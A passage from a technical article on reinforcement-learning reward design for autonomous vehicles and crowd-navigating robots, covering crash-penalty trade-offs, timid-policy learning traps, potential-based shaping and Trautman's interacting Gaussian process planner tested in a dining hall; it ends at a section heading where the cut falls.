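The second was LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving through crowds. It used the same crash penalty as *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving*, 1000 × (*v*² + 0.5), and its indifference point was 3.8 per cent. The published calculation mistakenly gives the drive that ends in a crash a return of −515.71. The reward function listed in the same paper yields about −2,342, and only that figure leads to 3.8 per cent.

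Knox and colleagues then converted these probabilities into distances. The routes were only about 40 and 20 metres long, so driving would score as well as standing still even if the car crashed every 1.02 kilometres under the first reward or every 0.11 kilometres under the second. For comparison, the researchers estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying the overall rate for that age group by 37. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, driving would score as well as standing still at about 2,000 times that estimated rate.

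The comparison is rough because Knox and colleagues had to guess several routes and speeds, and one of the nine rewards came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply. The human figures also count only crashes reported to the police, whereas a simulator can register every contact. Still, these problems are unlikely to account for a factor of 2,000.

### Too small for the road, too large for the learner

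The penalty of 1,000 that kept the simulated car from turning would also have been far too small for a real road. If a left turn covers about 200 metres, roughly the width of the simulated map, a car at the indifference point of 2.8 per cent would crash about once every 7 kilometres. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, cite human rates of one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres across the United States and one per 24,800 kilometres in harder settings such as San Francisco. With the same left-turn reward, the penalty would have to be about 3.5 million to make staying put the better choice unless the car could match the San Francisco rate, and about 114 million for the national rate.

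Learned policies fall far short of that standard, at least in difficult traffic. In *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025), policies trained with two of the simpler rewards collided in 42.5 and 35.5 per cent of test drives at a moderate traffic density. If staying put scores 0, driving with the 42.5 per cent policy is better only if the crash penalty is less than about 1.4 times the reward for success. For the 35.5 per cent policy, the limit is about 1.8 times. A penalty that reflected the cost of a crash to society would exceed both limits, and staying parked would correctly be the best choice for both policies.

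Many designers therefore choose a small penalty. Jaeger and colleagues award 100 points for a complete route, minus deductions for lesser faults, and end the drive at the first collision with a penalty of 1. They say the penalty has to be small enough not to punish the learner for starting to drive early in training. A crash halfway scores 49 and parking scores 0, so this reward would fail the 2021 audit. A crash scores higher than parking after the first 1 per cent of the route, which is 10 to 20 metres on their test routes.

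Other recent reward functions also penalise collisions lightly. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 for success and deducts 10 for hitting a vehicle or 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. The indifference points are crash probabilities of about 71 and 63 per cent, before counting smaller rewards for speed and progress. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), each waypoint is worth 0.25 and the collision penalty grows with speed. At 10 metres per second, the maximum penalty is 2, which the reward for eight waypoints offsets.

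The indifference point compares driving only with not driving at all. A trained policy can usually learn to drive better, so the indifference point doesn't imply that finished policies crash in most of their drives. Under the *CaRL* reward, a car that crashes halfway misses the remaining 50 points and also takes the penalty of 1. It therefore loses far more by taking a dangerous gap than by waiting briefly for a safe one.

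In Cornelisse and colleagues' simulation, drivers receive 1 for reaching a goal and lose 0.75 for each collision. If a collision ended the trip, driving would score better on average than standing still only when the chance of a collision was below 57 per cent. But the trip continues, so a driver who crashes once and then arrives still scores 0.25, more than one who never moves. After training, about 0.44 per cent of the drivers collided in 10,000 unfamiliar traffic scenes, and 99.8 per cent reached their goals. The scenes last nine seconds, so this amounts to roughly one collision per vehicle for every 34 minutes of driving, or about 28 kilometres at 50 kilometres an hour. That rate is fine for simulated traffic, which is what the researchers wanted, but far too high for a car on a public road.

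A reward with weak penalties can also stop a policy from getting any safer. *BXRL* (2026) follows one training run in the driving simulator HighJax. The policy first learned to avoid crashes by slowing down and keeping to the rightmost lane, and its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.85 over 4 million steps. It then learned to speed up and had more collisions, because the extra reward for speed outweighed the extra penalties.

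Some recent training methods don't fix one penalty in advance. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) gives each simulated driver its own randomly chosen reward weights during training, so one policy learns to drive under many different trade-offs. The designer then sets the weights when deploying the policy. The policy can therefore practise under light penalties without the finished vehicle having to use them, but someone still has to decide how much delay to accept for a given reduction in crash risk.

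## Why do learners settle on timid driving when a safe way through exists, and what prevents it?

A learner has to attempt a manoeuvre badly many times before it can do it well. If early attempts end in crashes often enough, standing still scores better than trying, so training makes the policy attempt the manoeuvre less often. The policy then misses the practice it needs to score better than standing still. This can happen even when the reward ranks a careful drive well above staying parked, so a designer who checks the reward may find nothing wrong with it.

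### The trap in numbers

Suppose a successful manoeuvre scores 30, a crash −1,000 and waiting 0. A learner that crashes in 30 per cent of its attempts averages −279 per attempt (0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 1,000). If practice cut its crash rate to 0.5 per cent, it would average about +25. Trying becomes better than waiting once the crash rate falls below 2.9 per cent.

Let *q* be the share of episodes in which the policy makes an attempt, and *p* the probability that an attempt ends in a crash. The average return is then *q*(30 − 1,030*p*), and training changes the policy to raise it. At the start, the return falls at a rate of 279 as *q* rises, so training lowers *q*. Reducing *p* raises the return at a rate of 1,030*q*, so the incentive to drive better weakens as attempts become rarer.

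The outcome depends on whether *p* or *q* falls faster. If *p* drops below 2.9 per cent while the policy is still making attempts, training favours more attempts and the vehicle learns to drive. If *q* reaches zero first, a slightly more skilful policy scores no better and a slightly bolder one scores worse, so training stops at this local optimum, even though a policy further away would score +25. Learning also takes far longer when attempts are rare. A learner that needs 10,000 attempts to become competent needs 10,000 episodes if it tries in every one, but ten million if it tries in one of every thousand.

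The clearest experimental case is the slip-road car, which learned to merge when its training started in lighter traffic, with no change to the reward.

Timidity can also be a passing stage of training. In *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving*, a planner guided by learned estimates drove through a simulated junction in Addis Ababa with 110 other vehicles and pedestrians. It first reduced near misses by slowing down, then gradually regained speed while near misses stayed low. Its performance levelled off after 150,000 to 200,000 recorded decisions.

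### Noisy updates from rare crashes

The training algorithm has to estimate the true averages from batches of attempts. If each batch contains 20 attempts, the practised learner, which crashes in 0.5 per cent of attempts, will have a crash in about one batch in ten. A batch with one crash averages −21.5, which makes waiting look better. At a crash rate of 2 per cent, trying is already better than waiting, with an average of +9.4, but a third of batches include a crash. These batches can therefore push a learner back below the indifference point after it has passed it.

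The mathematics of this is sound, but researchers seldom isolate the effect on a finished policy, partly because they avoid training on such penalties. *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* judged its own crash penalty, which reaches 36,500 at top speed, too large and too sparse for the policies it trained by trial and error, and gave them a smoother reward instead. Driving at top speed earned 0.05 per step, and the penalty for danger was 1/(9*t*²), where *t* is the estimated time to collision in seconds.

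One policy trained this way, using only its own driving experience, still became very conservative, avoiding near misses mainly by driving slowly. The designers' explanation is that frequent penalties hid the benefit of picking up speed. The formula makes this plausible, since the danger penalty cancels the whole reward for speed when the time to collision falls to about 1.5 seconds, and is 20 times as large at a third of a second. The time-to-collision estimate also assumes that everyone else holds their speed and direction, so the car would lose points even when another driver was about to give way. This experiment shows that a learner can become timid without a sparse penalty, but it does not separate the effect of noise from the effect of frequent punishment.

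### Value estimates that turn pessimistic

Many algorithms train a second network, the value function, to estimate the return the policy will get from each situation. After an action, the algorithm subtracts this estimate from the outcome to get the action's advantage. Training then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Cornelisse and colleagues describe how self-play, where one policy drives every vehicle in a scene, can produce timid driving. An untrained driver acting at random hits road edges and other vehicles far more often than it reaches its goal. If the episode continues after each collision, the penalties add up and the value function can become overly pessimistic. Most advantages are then negative, so training suppresses the actions that led to them, such as accelerating hard. The vehicles learn to stay safely on the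 road without heading for their goals.

The penalty need not be large for learners to settle on timid driving. Suppose a random driver loses 0.75 points each time it collides or leaves the road, which happens twice per scene, and earns 1 point for reaching its goal, which happens in one scene out of fifty. It averages 0.02 − 1.5 = −1.48 points per scene, while a parked car scores 0. An accurate value function would already include the expected penalties, so advantages would average zero, but accelerating would still have a negative advantage because it leads to more collisions.

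Cornelisse and colleagues offer this account as advice to other designers and report no experiment that shows it happening. Their own trained vehicles largely avoided the problem. In the test scenes, only 0.14 per cent of vehicles neither reached their goals nor made an error, and this is the group where frozen vehicles would show up. Some vehicles in those scenes start right next to their goals and can succeed by staying put. The team left such vehicles out of training, so standing still did not earn an easy reward there.

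Vehicles can fail to reach their goals because they lack practice. In a further test, the researchers placed goals behind 27 vehicles in 13 scenes, a situation that was rare in the training data. The share reaching their goals fell from 100 to 53.5 per cent, and 41.7 per cent neither arrived nor made an error. After 15 minutes of extra training on those 13 scenes, all the vehicles reached their goals. Those that had neither arrived nor made an error were not necessarily timid, since some may have driven the wrong way.

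### Exploration that dies out

A policy that has learned to wait can find something better only if it sometimes does something else. Designers therefore make some of its actions random, and usually reduce the share as training proceeds. In *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles*, every action is random at first. After about 320,000 training steps only one in ten is, and the share continues to fall towards 1 per cent. If the policy has become timid by then, it is unlikely to find a better way to drive.

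Random actions also rarely produce a complete maneuver. If a merge takes ten forward moves in a row and the policy makes each with a probability of one in ten, it will complete the sequence on average once in ten billion tries. Cornelisse and colleagues recommend an entropy bonus, which is extra reward for keeping actions varied, large enough that vehicles reach some goals by accident early on. If the bonus is too large, the policy will act partly at random near other vehicles and hit them.

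*Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* provides some experimental evidence that a learner's caution depends partly on the experience it learns from. Two policies had the same network design and the same type of learning algorithm, but one became very conservative and the other too aggressive. The aggressive one learned largely from the driving of a competent planner, so it had seen the rewards for speed but had not learned enough about avoiding collisions. The designers attribute the contrast mainly to the different experiences.

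### Waiting that costs nothing

In the worked example, waiting scores 0 however long it lasts. A time limit ends the episode and resets the vehicle, which would never happen to a car stuck at a real junction. Even if every step of waiting carries a penalty, the limit caps the total, so a permanent blockage scores no worse than a delay that lasts until the limit.

In *Enhance Sample Efficiency and Robustness of End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving*, Gao, Mu and colleagues (2022) warn that too heavy a penalty for straying from the lane leads a car in the CARLA simulator to a local optimum in which it waits for the episode to run out. They kept that penalty at 1 per step, compared with 200 for a collision. They give no figures to support the warning, and it concerns lane-keeping rather than crashes, but any penalty that a car can avoid by not moving could have the same effect.

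Gao and colleagues also subtracted 0.1 at every step to keep the car moving, but this probably did little. Their training episodes lasted 1,000 steps unless the car crashed or left its lane, so a car that drove and a car that waited both lost 100 points. A car that crashed after 100 steps lost only 10, which reduced the effective penalty for crashing by 90 points. The reward for speed, up to 8 points a step within the desired speed, was a much stronger incentive to move.

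A time penalty does favour action if reaching the goal ends the episode. Suppose the learner in the worked example loses 1 point for each step it waits, over 300 steps. Waiting now scores −300, so even the untrained learner does better by trying, at −279. But the penalty achieves this by making reckless attempts score better than waiting. The indifference point has risen from 2.9 to 32 per cent, so a fully trained policy would try at almost a one-in-three chance of a crash rather than wait until the limit.

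Rewards for speed carry the same risk. The freeway study subtracts half the squared difference between the car's actual and desired speeds, and 20 for a collision. If the desired speed is 20 metres per second, slowing to 13 loses 24.5 points every second, more than the collision penalty. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) instead multiplies progress along the route by scores for lane-keeping, speed, comfort and time to collision. These scores never fall below 0.1, so poor driving reduces the reward for moving forward but does not make it negative. A crash replaces the whole reward for a 3.2-second stretch with −5. Waiting still earns no progress reward, even when it is justified, so the policy has to learn the value of waiting from the crashes it avoids.

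### Raising the penalty as the driving improves

Knox and colleagues propose starting with a small crash penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves. In the worked example, trying is better than waiting when the penalty is below 30(1 − *p*)/*p*.

| Crash rate per attempt | Penalty at which trying and waiting score the same |
|---|---|
| 30% | 70 |
| 10% | 270 |
| 5% | 570 |
| 2% | 1,470 |
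| 0.5% | 5,970 |

A designer could therefore begin with a penalty of 50, move to 200 once the crash rate is below 10 per cent, and move to the full 1,000 only once it is below 2.9 per cent. Knox and colleagues insist that the true reward should stay fixed, because it represents what the designer wants. The lighter penalty is only a temporary aid, and once it is removed, the best policy is the same as if it had never been used.

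They did not test the idea of raising the collision penalty gradually during training, and it could fail in several ways. If the penalty rises faster than the driving improves, the learner still settles on timid driving, only later. If it rises too slowly, the policy may settle into reckless habits and have too little randomness left to change them. Each increase also makes the value function's estimates out of date, because they were learned under a lighter penalty. If training ends before the penalty reaches its full value, the finished policy will accept more risk than intended. Some algorithms adjust the penalty automatically to meet a stated limit on crashes, so the designer chooses that limit instead of a schedule.

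Gao and colleagues tested a related method, which changes how often the learner sees crashes rather than how heavily they are penalised. They stored the final moments of episodes that ended in collisions or lane departures separately from ordinary driving. Training began with only ordinary data, and the share of failure data then rose with the success rate, up to half. They capped the share partly because too many failures could make the policy overly conservative. On random stretches of road, the method raised the success rate from 64.7 to 79.7 per cent and cut collisions from 26.3 to 14.3 per cent, without increasing the number of unfinished runs. The extra failure data evidently helped, but this comparison cannot show whether introducing it gradually mattered.

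### Starting from a competent driver

A learner that can already drive may never settle on timid driving. Knox and colleagues recommend beginning with a good policy, which a designer can get through imitation, by training a network to copy recorded human driving or a planner's choices. In the worked example, a starting policy that crashed in 2 per cent of attempts would average +9.4, so training would reinforce its attempts from the start.

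A copied policy must crash rarely enough for the penalty it will face in further training. Cornelisse and colleagues note that the two leading imitation-based models in a 2024 traffic simulation challenge had collisions in 5 to 6 per cent of scenarios. At a crash rate of 5 per cent, attempts in the worked example average −21.5, so further training would teach even this policy to stop trying. A designer could combine the two remedies by starting the copied policy with a penalty below 570. An untrained value function is another risk, because its first estimates may be poor enough to spoil the copied policy before they improve.

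In the Addis Ababa simulation, a policy that repeatedly copied the choices of an improving planner had few near misses and kept a reasonable speed. It did better than the timid and the aggressive policies trained by reinforcement learning on the same amount of data, and eventually matched the researchers' original planning method. This is good evidence for imitation when a competent planner exists, but the resulting policy depends on that planner's model of traffic, including any errors in predicting who will give way.

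### Separate estimates for crashes and progress

Designers can also leave the reward alone and change how the network learns to estimate value. A network usually learns by reducing the square of its error. If it misjudges a 36,500-point crash penalty by 10 per cent, the squared error is over 13 million. If it completely misses the 4-point penalty for one stationary step, the squared error is 16. Training will therefore concentrate on the crash, and the network may learn little about whether driving on is better than waiting.

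*Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* splits the value into two parts, one for speed and smoothness and one for collisions. The network first predicts whether each part is zero, as it often is, and if not, predicts its size. The two parts add up to the total value, so the split does not change which policy is best.

The planner has to choose each action by the combined value of its progress and collision estimates, and only then update the two estimates. If it picked the best action for each one separately, the progress estimate would be based on driving fast and the collision estimate on staying parked, and no single action could achieve their sum.

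Splitting the value function cannot correct a wrong collision estimate. If the network predicts danger in a safe gap, waiting will still have the higher total value. The paper does not compare the split with an undivided value function, so the benefit rests on the designers' judgement.

They did test another safeguard, which keeps each new learned estimate between lower and upper bounds that the planner calculates separately. Without these bounds, the planner became too optimistic, rarely slowed down and had more near misses. The lower bound could also limit excessive pessimism, but that error did not appear in the test.

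### Whether a crash ends the episode

Ending an episode at a crash changes the score even if the crash penalty stays the same, because the learner misses the gains or losses that would have followed. This makes the crash 20 points worse if the rest of the episode would have gained 20 points, and 20 points better if it would have lost 20.

Cornelisse and colleagues compare letting a vehicle in their simulator carry on after a collision, stopping it where it is, and removing it from the scene. Carrying on exposes the vehicle to varied situations, including many useless ones, and lets penalties accumulate. Stopping is closest to a real crash, but other vehicles then have to learn to drive around the wreck.

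If a vehicle is removed when it crashes, the designer doesn't need a crash penalty. A crash then scores 0, the same as waiting, and reaching the goal scores 1. Any chance of success makes trying worthwhile, so the value function cannot become pessimistic and trap the learner in timid driving. But an action certain to cause a crash scores the same as a justified wait. Early in training, most vehicles would also last no more than ten steps, or one second, so they would rarely encounter later parts of the scene. The designers chose to let vehicles continue after a crash, with penalties, but report no experiment comparing the three options.

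*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) found that ending the episode at a collision can cause the opposite of timidity. The study trained a robot arm to reach a target among pillars. In preliminary runs in which collisions ended the episode, the policy without a safety term in its reward collapsed to a 100 per cent collision rate. The researchers then let the arm pass through the simulated pillars with a penalty of 0.2 per step. They describe the collapse as a failure to learn, but the reward likely encouraged it. The arm loses points at every step for its distance from the target and for time taken, so an early crash can spare it further losses.

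### Potential-based shaping

Reward shaping gives the learner hints, such as points for getting closer to the goal or penalties for getting close to people. Knox and colleagues found it in 13 of the 19 driving publications they reviewed. They examined eight of those 13 in detail, and none explicitly separated the hints from the reward that defines the task. Hints can distort the task, so a car that earns points for progress may drive in circles to collect them, and a robot that loses points for every moment near a person may stay out of crowds altogether.

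Potential-based shaping avoids this by paying only for changes. The designer assigns each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, which is higher in better states. When the robot moves from *s* to *s*′, it receives an extra reward of

*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

where γ is the discount. Over a whole episode of *T* steps, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving γ^*T*Φ(*s*_*T*) − Φ(*s*₀). If the final potential is zero, the total is −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on where the robot started and not on anything it did.

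Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal in metres and γ is 0.99. A robot 3 metres away that moves 10 centimetres closer receives a reward of 0.129. If it then moves back, it receives −0.07. The discounted total is about 0.06, exactly what the robot would have received for standing still for two steps, so it gains nothing by going back and forth. A potential-based penalty for closeness to people works the same way. The robot loses reward as it approaches somebody and regains it as it moves away, so crossing a crowd need not leave it with a large total penalty.

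In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell proved that this form of shaping leaves the set of best policies unchanged. The guarantee holds only if the robot can observe the full state and the potential depends only on that state. The shaping must also use the same discount as the task, and the potential must be zero when an episode ends. The guarantee does not cover the robot arm's safety term, despite its name, because the designers subtract the potential itself at every step rather than basing the reward on changes in it.

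Reward shaping that is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged can still change which policy training finds. It can help a learner move past timid driving by rewarding partial progress before its first success. It cannot help if standing still is the best policy under the original reward, because standing still remains the best policy after shaping.

### Potential-based shaping in dense crowds

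Zhang and colleagues used this kind of shaping in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*. Their simulated robot crosses a 3-by-3-metre arena to a random goal within 100 steps. Training crowds contained 11 to 16 pedestrians and test crowds up to 21, or 2.33 people per square metre. Rule-based programs controlled the pedestrians, so the results do not show how real people would respond.

The potential decreases as the robot gets farther from the goal or closer to people, most steeply inside a small "intimate" zone around each person. In a dense crowd, the penalties for closeness could add up to more than the goal term, so the researchers scale them down as more people come near. Without the scaling, for example, ten neighbours contributing 0.2 each would contribute 2 in total.

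They ran 500 test episodes for each combination of method and crowd size, 100 for each of five training runs. Safe success means the robot reached its goal without touching anyone.

| Method | 11 people | 15 people | 17 people | 19 people | 21 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled shaping | 96.2% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 93.6% | 86.4% |
| Shaping without scaling | 97.8% | 93.2% | 91.6% | 90.8% | 80.4% |
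| No shaping | 95.8% | 95.6% | 92.6% | 88.0% | 79.6% |
| ORCA | 95.2% | 92.8% | 87.8% | 83.6% | 74.8% |

Within the range of crowd sizes used in training, shaping made little difference. With 21 people, scaled shaping was 6.8 percentage points better than no shaping, while unscaled shaping gained less than a point. The five runs without shaping had a standard deviation of 6.7 points, so the 6.8-point gain is only about twice its standard error. This is promising evidence for scaling, but the gain could still be due to chance.

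How the robot represented the crowd mattered far more than shaping. The policy received the positions of a limited number of nearby people, sorted by distance. With 21 people, safe success fell from 86.4 to 2.0 per cent when the researchers removed the limit, and it was 14.8 per cent without the sorting. Removing the limit did not lower safe success in crowds of up to 15.

The robot with scaled shaping moved below the low-speed threshold in less than 1 per cent of time steps, while ORCA froze more as the crowd grew, even though it had the exact position and velocity of every pedestrian. This does not show that shaping prevented freezing, because the comparison of the three reward designs covers only safe success. The unshaped robot also succeeded in about 95 per cent of episodes with up to 15 people, so it cannot have been caught in the learning trap.

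All three reward designs include a collision penalty, but Zhang and colleagues never varied its size, so the experiment does not test their warning about large penalties.

They acknowledge that the formal guarantee does not cover their robot, because it sees only part of the crowd while the potential is computed from the simulator's full information. Their published algorithm also does not set the potential to zero at the end of an episode, so a robot that runs out of time far from its goal scores lower than one that gets close. This probably discourages waiting.

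### Experiments that vary the crash weight

To test directly whether heavy crash penalties trap learners in timid driving, researchers could train the same learner under several penalties and count crashes and unfinished trips separately, but such experiments are rare. Researchers told Knox and colleagues how they had designed the rewards in eight publications. In all eight cases, they had adjusted the rewards by trial and error until the policy drove satisfactorily. The failures along the way are informative, but papers that print only the final reward weights leave them out.

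*Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025) varies the reward weights for a simulated car that has to recover from a skid while avoiding a collision. With the standard weights, the car succeeded in 81.8 per cent of episodes. Raising the safety weight to 1.2 lowered the success rate, as did reducing the progress weight to 0.1, but the largest drop came from reducing the stability weight. The researchers suggest that an excessive safety penalty makes the car too conservative during the recovery. This is consistent with a learner settling on timid driving, but a lower success rate can mean more crashes as well as more unfinished manoeuvres. Each policy also had only 100 test episodes, so chance alone could easily shift the success rate by 4 percentage points.

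Racing lets researchers measure collisions and overtaking separately. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) learns the weights for each to control how aggressive or timid a simulated car is. It measures how fast the car is closing on an opponent when they collide and whether the car gets past. A timid car would score well on the first measure and badly on the second.

Tests by Gao and colleagues show that a crash count alone can be misleading. A standard algorithm, soft actor-critic, collided in only 8 per cent of runs, compared with 14.3 per cent for their own method. But soft actor-critic left 41 per cent of runs incomplete and covered an average of 55.5 metres, compared with 243.5 for their method. It therefore crashed about once every 700 metres, while their method crashed about once every 1,700.

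## How does expecting people to make room let a robot cross a crowd?

To keep a robot from freezing, Trautman forecasts the paths of the robot and the people around it together, so that the paths bend around each other. The planner can then choose a route through a gap that has not opened yet. He and Krause introduced this method in 2010 as "interacting Gaussian processes", and he later tested it on a robot in the Caltech dining hall.

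### A forecast for each person and for the robot

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole paths. A function called the kernel sets how closely a person's positions at different times are related, which makes smooth paths more probable than jagged ones. Trautman chose a kernel that favours straight walking with mild curves, allowed for sensor noise, and fitted the settings to recorded tracks.

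The method treats a person's destination as if it were a sighting at the end of the path. The forecast error then grows in the middle of the route and shrinks again towards the end, whereas with a Kalman filter it grows at every step. The robot's own path is forecast in the same way from its destination, and the designer decides how close the robot must get to it. Trautman suggests that half a metre is close enough for a robot delivering plates, but not for one putting rivets into an aircraft wing.

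The planner is not given each diner's destination, so Trautman also built a multiple-goal version. He used recorded tracks to find the spots where people lingered, mostly around the food counters, and to estimate how often and how quickly people walked between them. The forecast for each person then combines several possible routes, giving more weight to those that fit the person's track so far.

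### The term that links the forecasts

Let *f*₀ be the robot's path and *f*₁ to *f*ₙ the paths of the *n* people. If nobody reacted to anybody else, the probability of a complete set of paths would be the product of the individual forecasts *p*₀ to *p*ₙ. Trautman multiplies this product by an interaction term, ψ:

*p*(*f*₀, *f*₁, …, *f*ₙ) = (1/*Z*) × ψ(*f*₀, *f*₁, …, *f*ₙ) × *p*₀(*f*₀) × *p*₁(*f*₁) × … × *p*ₙ(*f*ₙ).

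Each forecast uses all the sightings so far, and the constant *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. The interaction term is itself a product, with one factor for each pair at each time step:

1 − α exp(−*d*²/2*h*²).

In this formula, *d* is the distance between the pair, *h* is a safety margin, and α sets how strongly the term discourages close approaches. Trautman set α between 0.9 and 0.99, and *h* to the closest distance at which he saw pedestrians pass each other. He prints the formula with the plain distance but plots it with the squared distance, and *h* is a length only in the squared version.

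With α at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when two paths meet, 0.40 when they are *h* apart, 0.87 at twice that distance and 0.99 at three times. A set of paths therefore loses nearly all of its probability if any two paths meet even once, but very little if everyone stays well apart.

### How the gap opens

In the earlier example, four people walk side by side down a 4-metre corridor, leaving gaps of 40 centimetres, and the robot needs 50. Let *h* be 0.5 metres, about the width of a body, and α be 0.99. Suppose each person's forecast is centred on a straight path ahead, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres to either side.

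If everyone keeps straight, the robot hits the two people in the middle. When it draws level with the row, the product of the factors for all ten pairs is 0.057. If the two people in the middle each move 20 centimetres outwards, the product rises to 0.120. Under their forecasts, a shift of that size is 0.80 times as likely as walking straight for each person, or 0.64 times for both. Even so, the set of paths in which they open a gap is 1.35 times as probable as the set in which everyone keeps straight.

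The advantage grows the longer the robot stays beside the row. The interaction term has a factor for every time step, but a smooth sidestep counts roughly once, because neighbouring positions on a smooth path shift together. If the robot is level with the row for five time steps, the set with the gap is about 27 times as probable.

Trautman's non-cooperative planner uses the same interaction term but fixes each person on their most likely path. It can therefore vary only the robot's route, and no route fits in this corridor.

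### From planning to inference

Most planners search for the path with the lowest total penalty. Trautman's planner instead uses statistical inference to estimate the most probable set of paths for the robot and the people around it, and the robot follows its own path in that set. After each step, the planner repeats the estimate with new observations. In effect, the robot does what the model predicts a person with the same destination would do.

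Finding the most probable set of paths is still a form of cost minimisation. Taking the negative logarithm of the formula turns its products into a sum of penalties, one for each departure from an individual forecast and one for each close approach, and the most probable set of paths has the lowest total. Unlike the planner in the freezing argument, this one can vary other people's predicted paths as well as the robot's own, which can reduce the lowest total penalty.

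An exact calculation is not practical, partly because there may be several good answers. Two people walking straight at each other can both step left or both step right, and averaging the two would send them into each other. Trautman therefore uses importance sampling. The planner draws a random path for everyone from the individual forecasts and weights the whole set by ψ, the only factor by which the target distribution differs from the one being sampled. Many weighted sets approximate the full distribution.

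The robot had to replan about ten times a second, so the planner considered only the five people most likely to collide with it. The multiple-goal version also considered only the three most likely combinations of destination and travel time for each person.

### If people do not yield

A robot that heads for a gap before it exists may force people to open it, and may hit anyone who doesn't. For this reason, Trautman rejected a model in which people respond to the robot's path but the robot does not respond to theirs. He argued that a robot planning this way would act as though it controlled the crowd, which would make it obnoxious and possibly dangerous.

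With interacting Gaussian processes, the robot also gives way, by an amount that depends on the spread of the forecasts. If a robot and a person must move apart by a certain distance, they will most probably split it in proportion to the variances of their sideways positions. With equal standard deviations, each does half of the dodging. If the standard deviation is 0.3 metres for the robot and 0.1 for the person, the robot does 90 per cent of it. A designer who wants to be cautious about how much people will cooperate can therefore narrow the forecasts for them. Narrowing them too far would make the planner non-cooperative again and bring back the freezing problem.

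New sightings can also correct a mistaken expectation that people will make room. As the row in the corridor gets closer without parting, each person has less time to move aside, so the forecasts narrow. With a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, the set of paths with the gap is 27 times as probable as the set without it. At 0.1 metres, it is only about three-quarters as probable, and the planner has to find another way or slow down. Trautman says the robot did steer around unyielding people in the dining hall, though he gives no count. This only works if the robot can still turn or stop once it detects that people aren't moving aside, which was easy for such a slow robot.

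As a last safeguard, the dining-hall robot stopped moving forward when a collision was imminent, but kept turning on the spot to look for a way through. In one run, a diner noticed this and kept stepping in front of the robot as it turned, which Trautman called the "robot dance".

Malmir and colleagues found in simulation that stopping can increase collisions. They made their service robot stop moving forward whenever its estimated time to collision with a pedestrian fell below a threshold. With ten pedestrians, a threshold of half a second reduced collisions only from 17.4 to 16.4 per cent of episodes. A threshold of two seconds raised them to 30.9 per cent, because people walked into the stopped robot. These simulated pedestrians steered around the robot but never slowed down for it, so the test probably overstates the problem. Malmir and colleagues still consider a temporary stop the safer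 way to fail among real people.

### The Caltech dining-hall trial

Trautman first tried the new planner on the ETH Zurich doorway video, where the non-cooperative planner had taken detours. The new planner's routes averaged 370 pixels, about 2 per cent shorter than those of the people who made the crossing, and kept about as far from others as those people did. The crowd in the video had parted for a real pedestrian, so the test could not show whether people would part for a robot. But early in each crossing, the new planner predicted the opening, which the non-cooperative planner failed to do.

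The dining-hall trial took about three months. The robot had to travel 6 metres through the lunchtime crowd, between a buffet and a pizza counter. Three pairs of cameras in the ceiling tracked people and sent their positions to the robot. Signs at the entrances warned diners about the robot, but nobody told them how to behave around it.

People can make room only for a robot they notice, and an early version of the robot was too small to stand out in the crowd. Trautman added a sun hat, a tablet playing a film as its face, and camera arms that gave it the bulk of a human torso.

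Trautman attempted around 800 runs and collected data on 488. Of these, 126 used the non-cooperative planner, 108 the multiple-goal version of interacting Gaussian processes, 89 the basic version, and 80 the stop-and-go planner based on the dynamic window approach. In the other 85, people steered the robot by remote control. Crowd density reached about 1 person per square metre, which he describes as shoulder to shoulder. He counted a run as unsafe if he had to trigger the emergency stop.

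The non-cooperative planner was unsafe more than three times as often as the multiple-goal version, but it also faced denser crowds. The last column of the table uses each planner's failure rate at each density to estimate how often it would have been unsafe in the non-cooperative planner's mix of crowds.

| Planner | Unsafe runs | Unsafe runs, adjusted for density |
|---|---|---|
| Non-cooperative | 63% | 63% |
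| Interacting Gaussian processes, basic | 28% | 42% |
| Interacting Gaussian processes, multiple goals | 19% | 32% |

After this adjustment, the non-cooperative planner is unsafe about twice as often as the multiple-goal version. The estimate is rough because the multiple-goal version made only five runs in the two densest groups, all of them unsafe. The basic version was also safer than the non-cooperative planner, even though it lacked that planner's detailed forecasts of people's destinations. Trautman concludes that modelling cooperation matters more than forecasting each individual in detail.

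He also reports that the multiple-goal version performed comparably with human drivers at densities near 1 person per square metre. Its travel times in completed runs were comparable, but its safety was not. Above 0.8 people per square metre, all the planners he compared on safety failed consistently, whereas the human drivers never needed an emergency stop, which Trautman treats as true by definition. Travel time in completed runs is also a weak test, because even the non-cooperative planner did respectably on it. That planner finished mainly when the crowd happened to leave a clear path.

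The stop-and-go planner kept the robot completely still while it waited, and it never got through a crowd averaging more than 0.55 people per square metre. The planner that used interacting Gaussian processes kept the robot turning. Trautman thinks this movement helped people understand what the robot was trying to do, so some of the difference in performance may come from the turning rather than the forecasts.

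Trautman designed the planners, followed the robot in every run and decided when to stop it. He tried to behave the same way each time but acknowledges that his presence probably affected the crowd. The trial also used one slow robot in one room, with cameras overhead instead of on the robot. The trial's two main measures, emergency stops and travel time, do not show how far people had to move aside, so a run in which the robot forced its way through could count as a success.

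### A successor with no tuned interaction term

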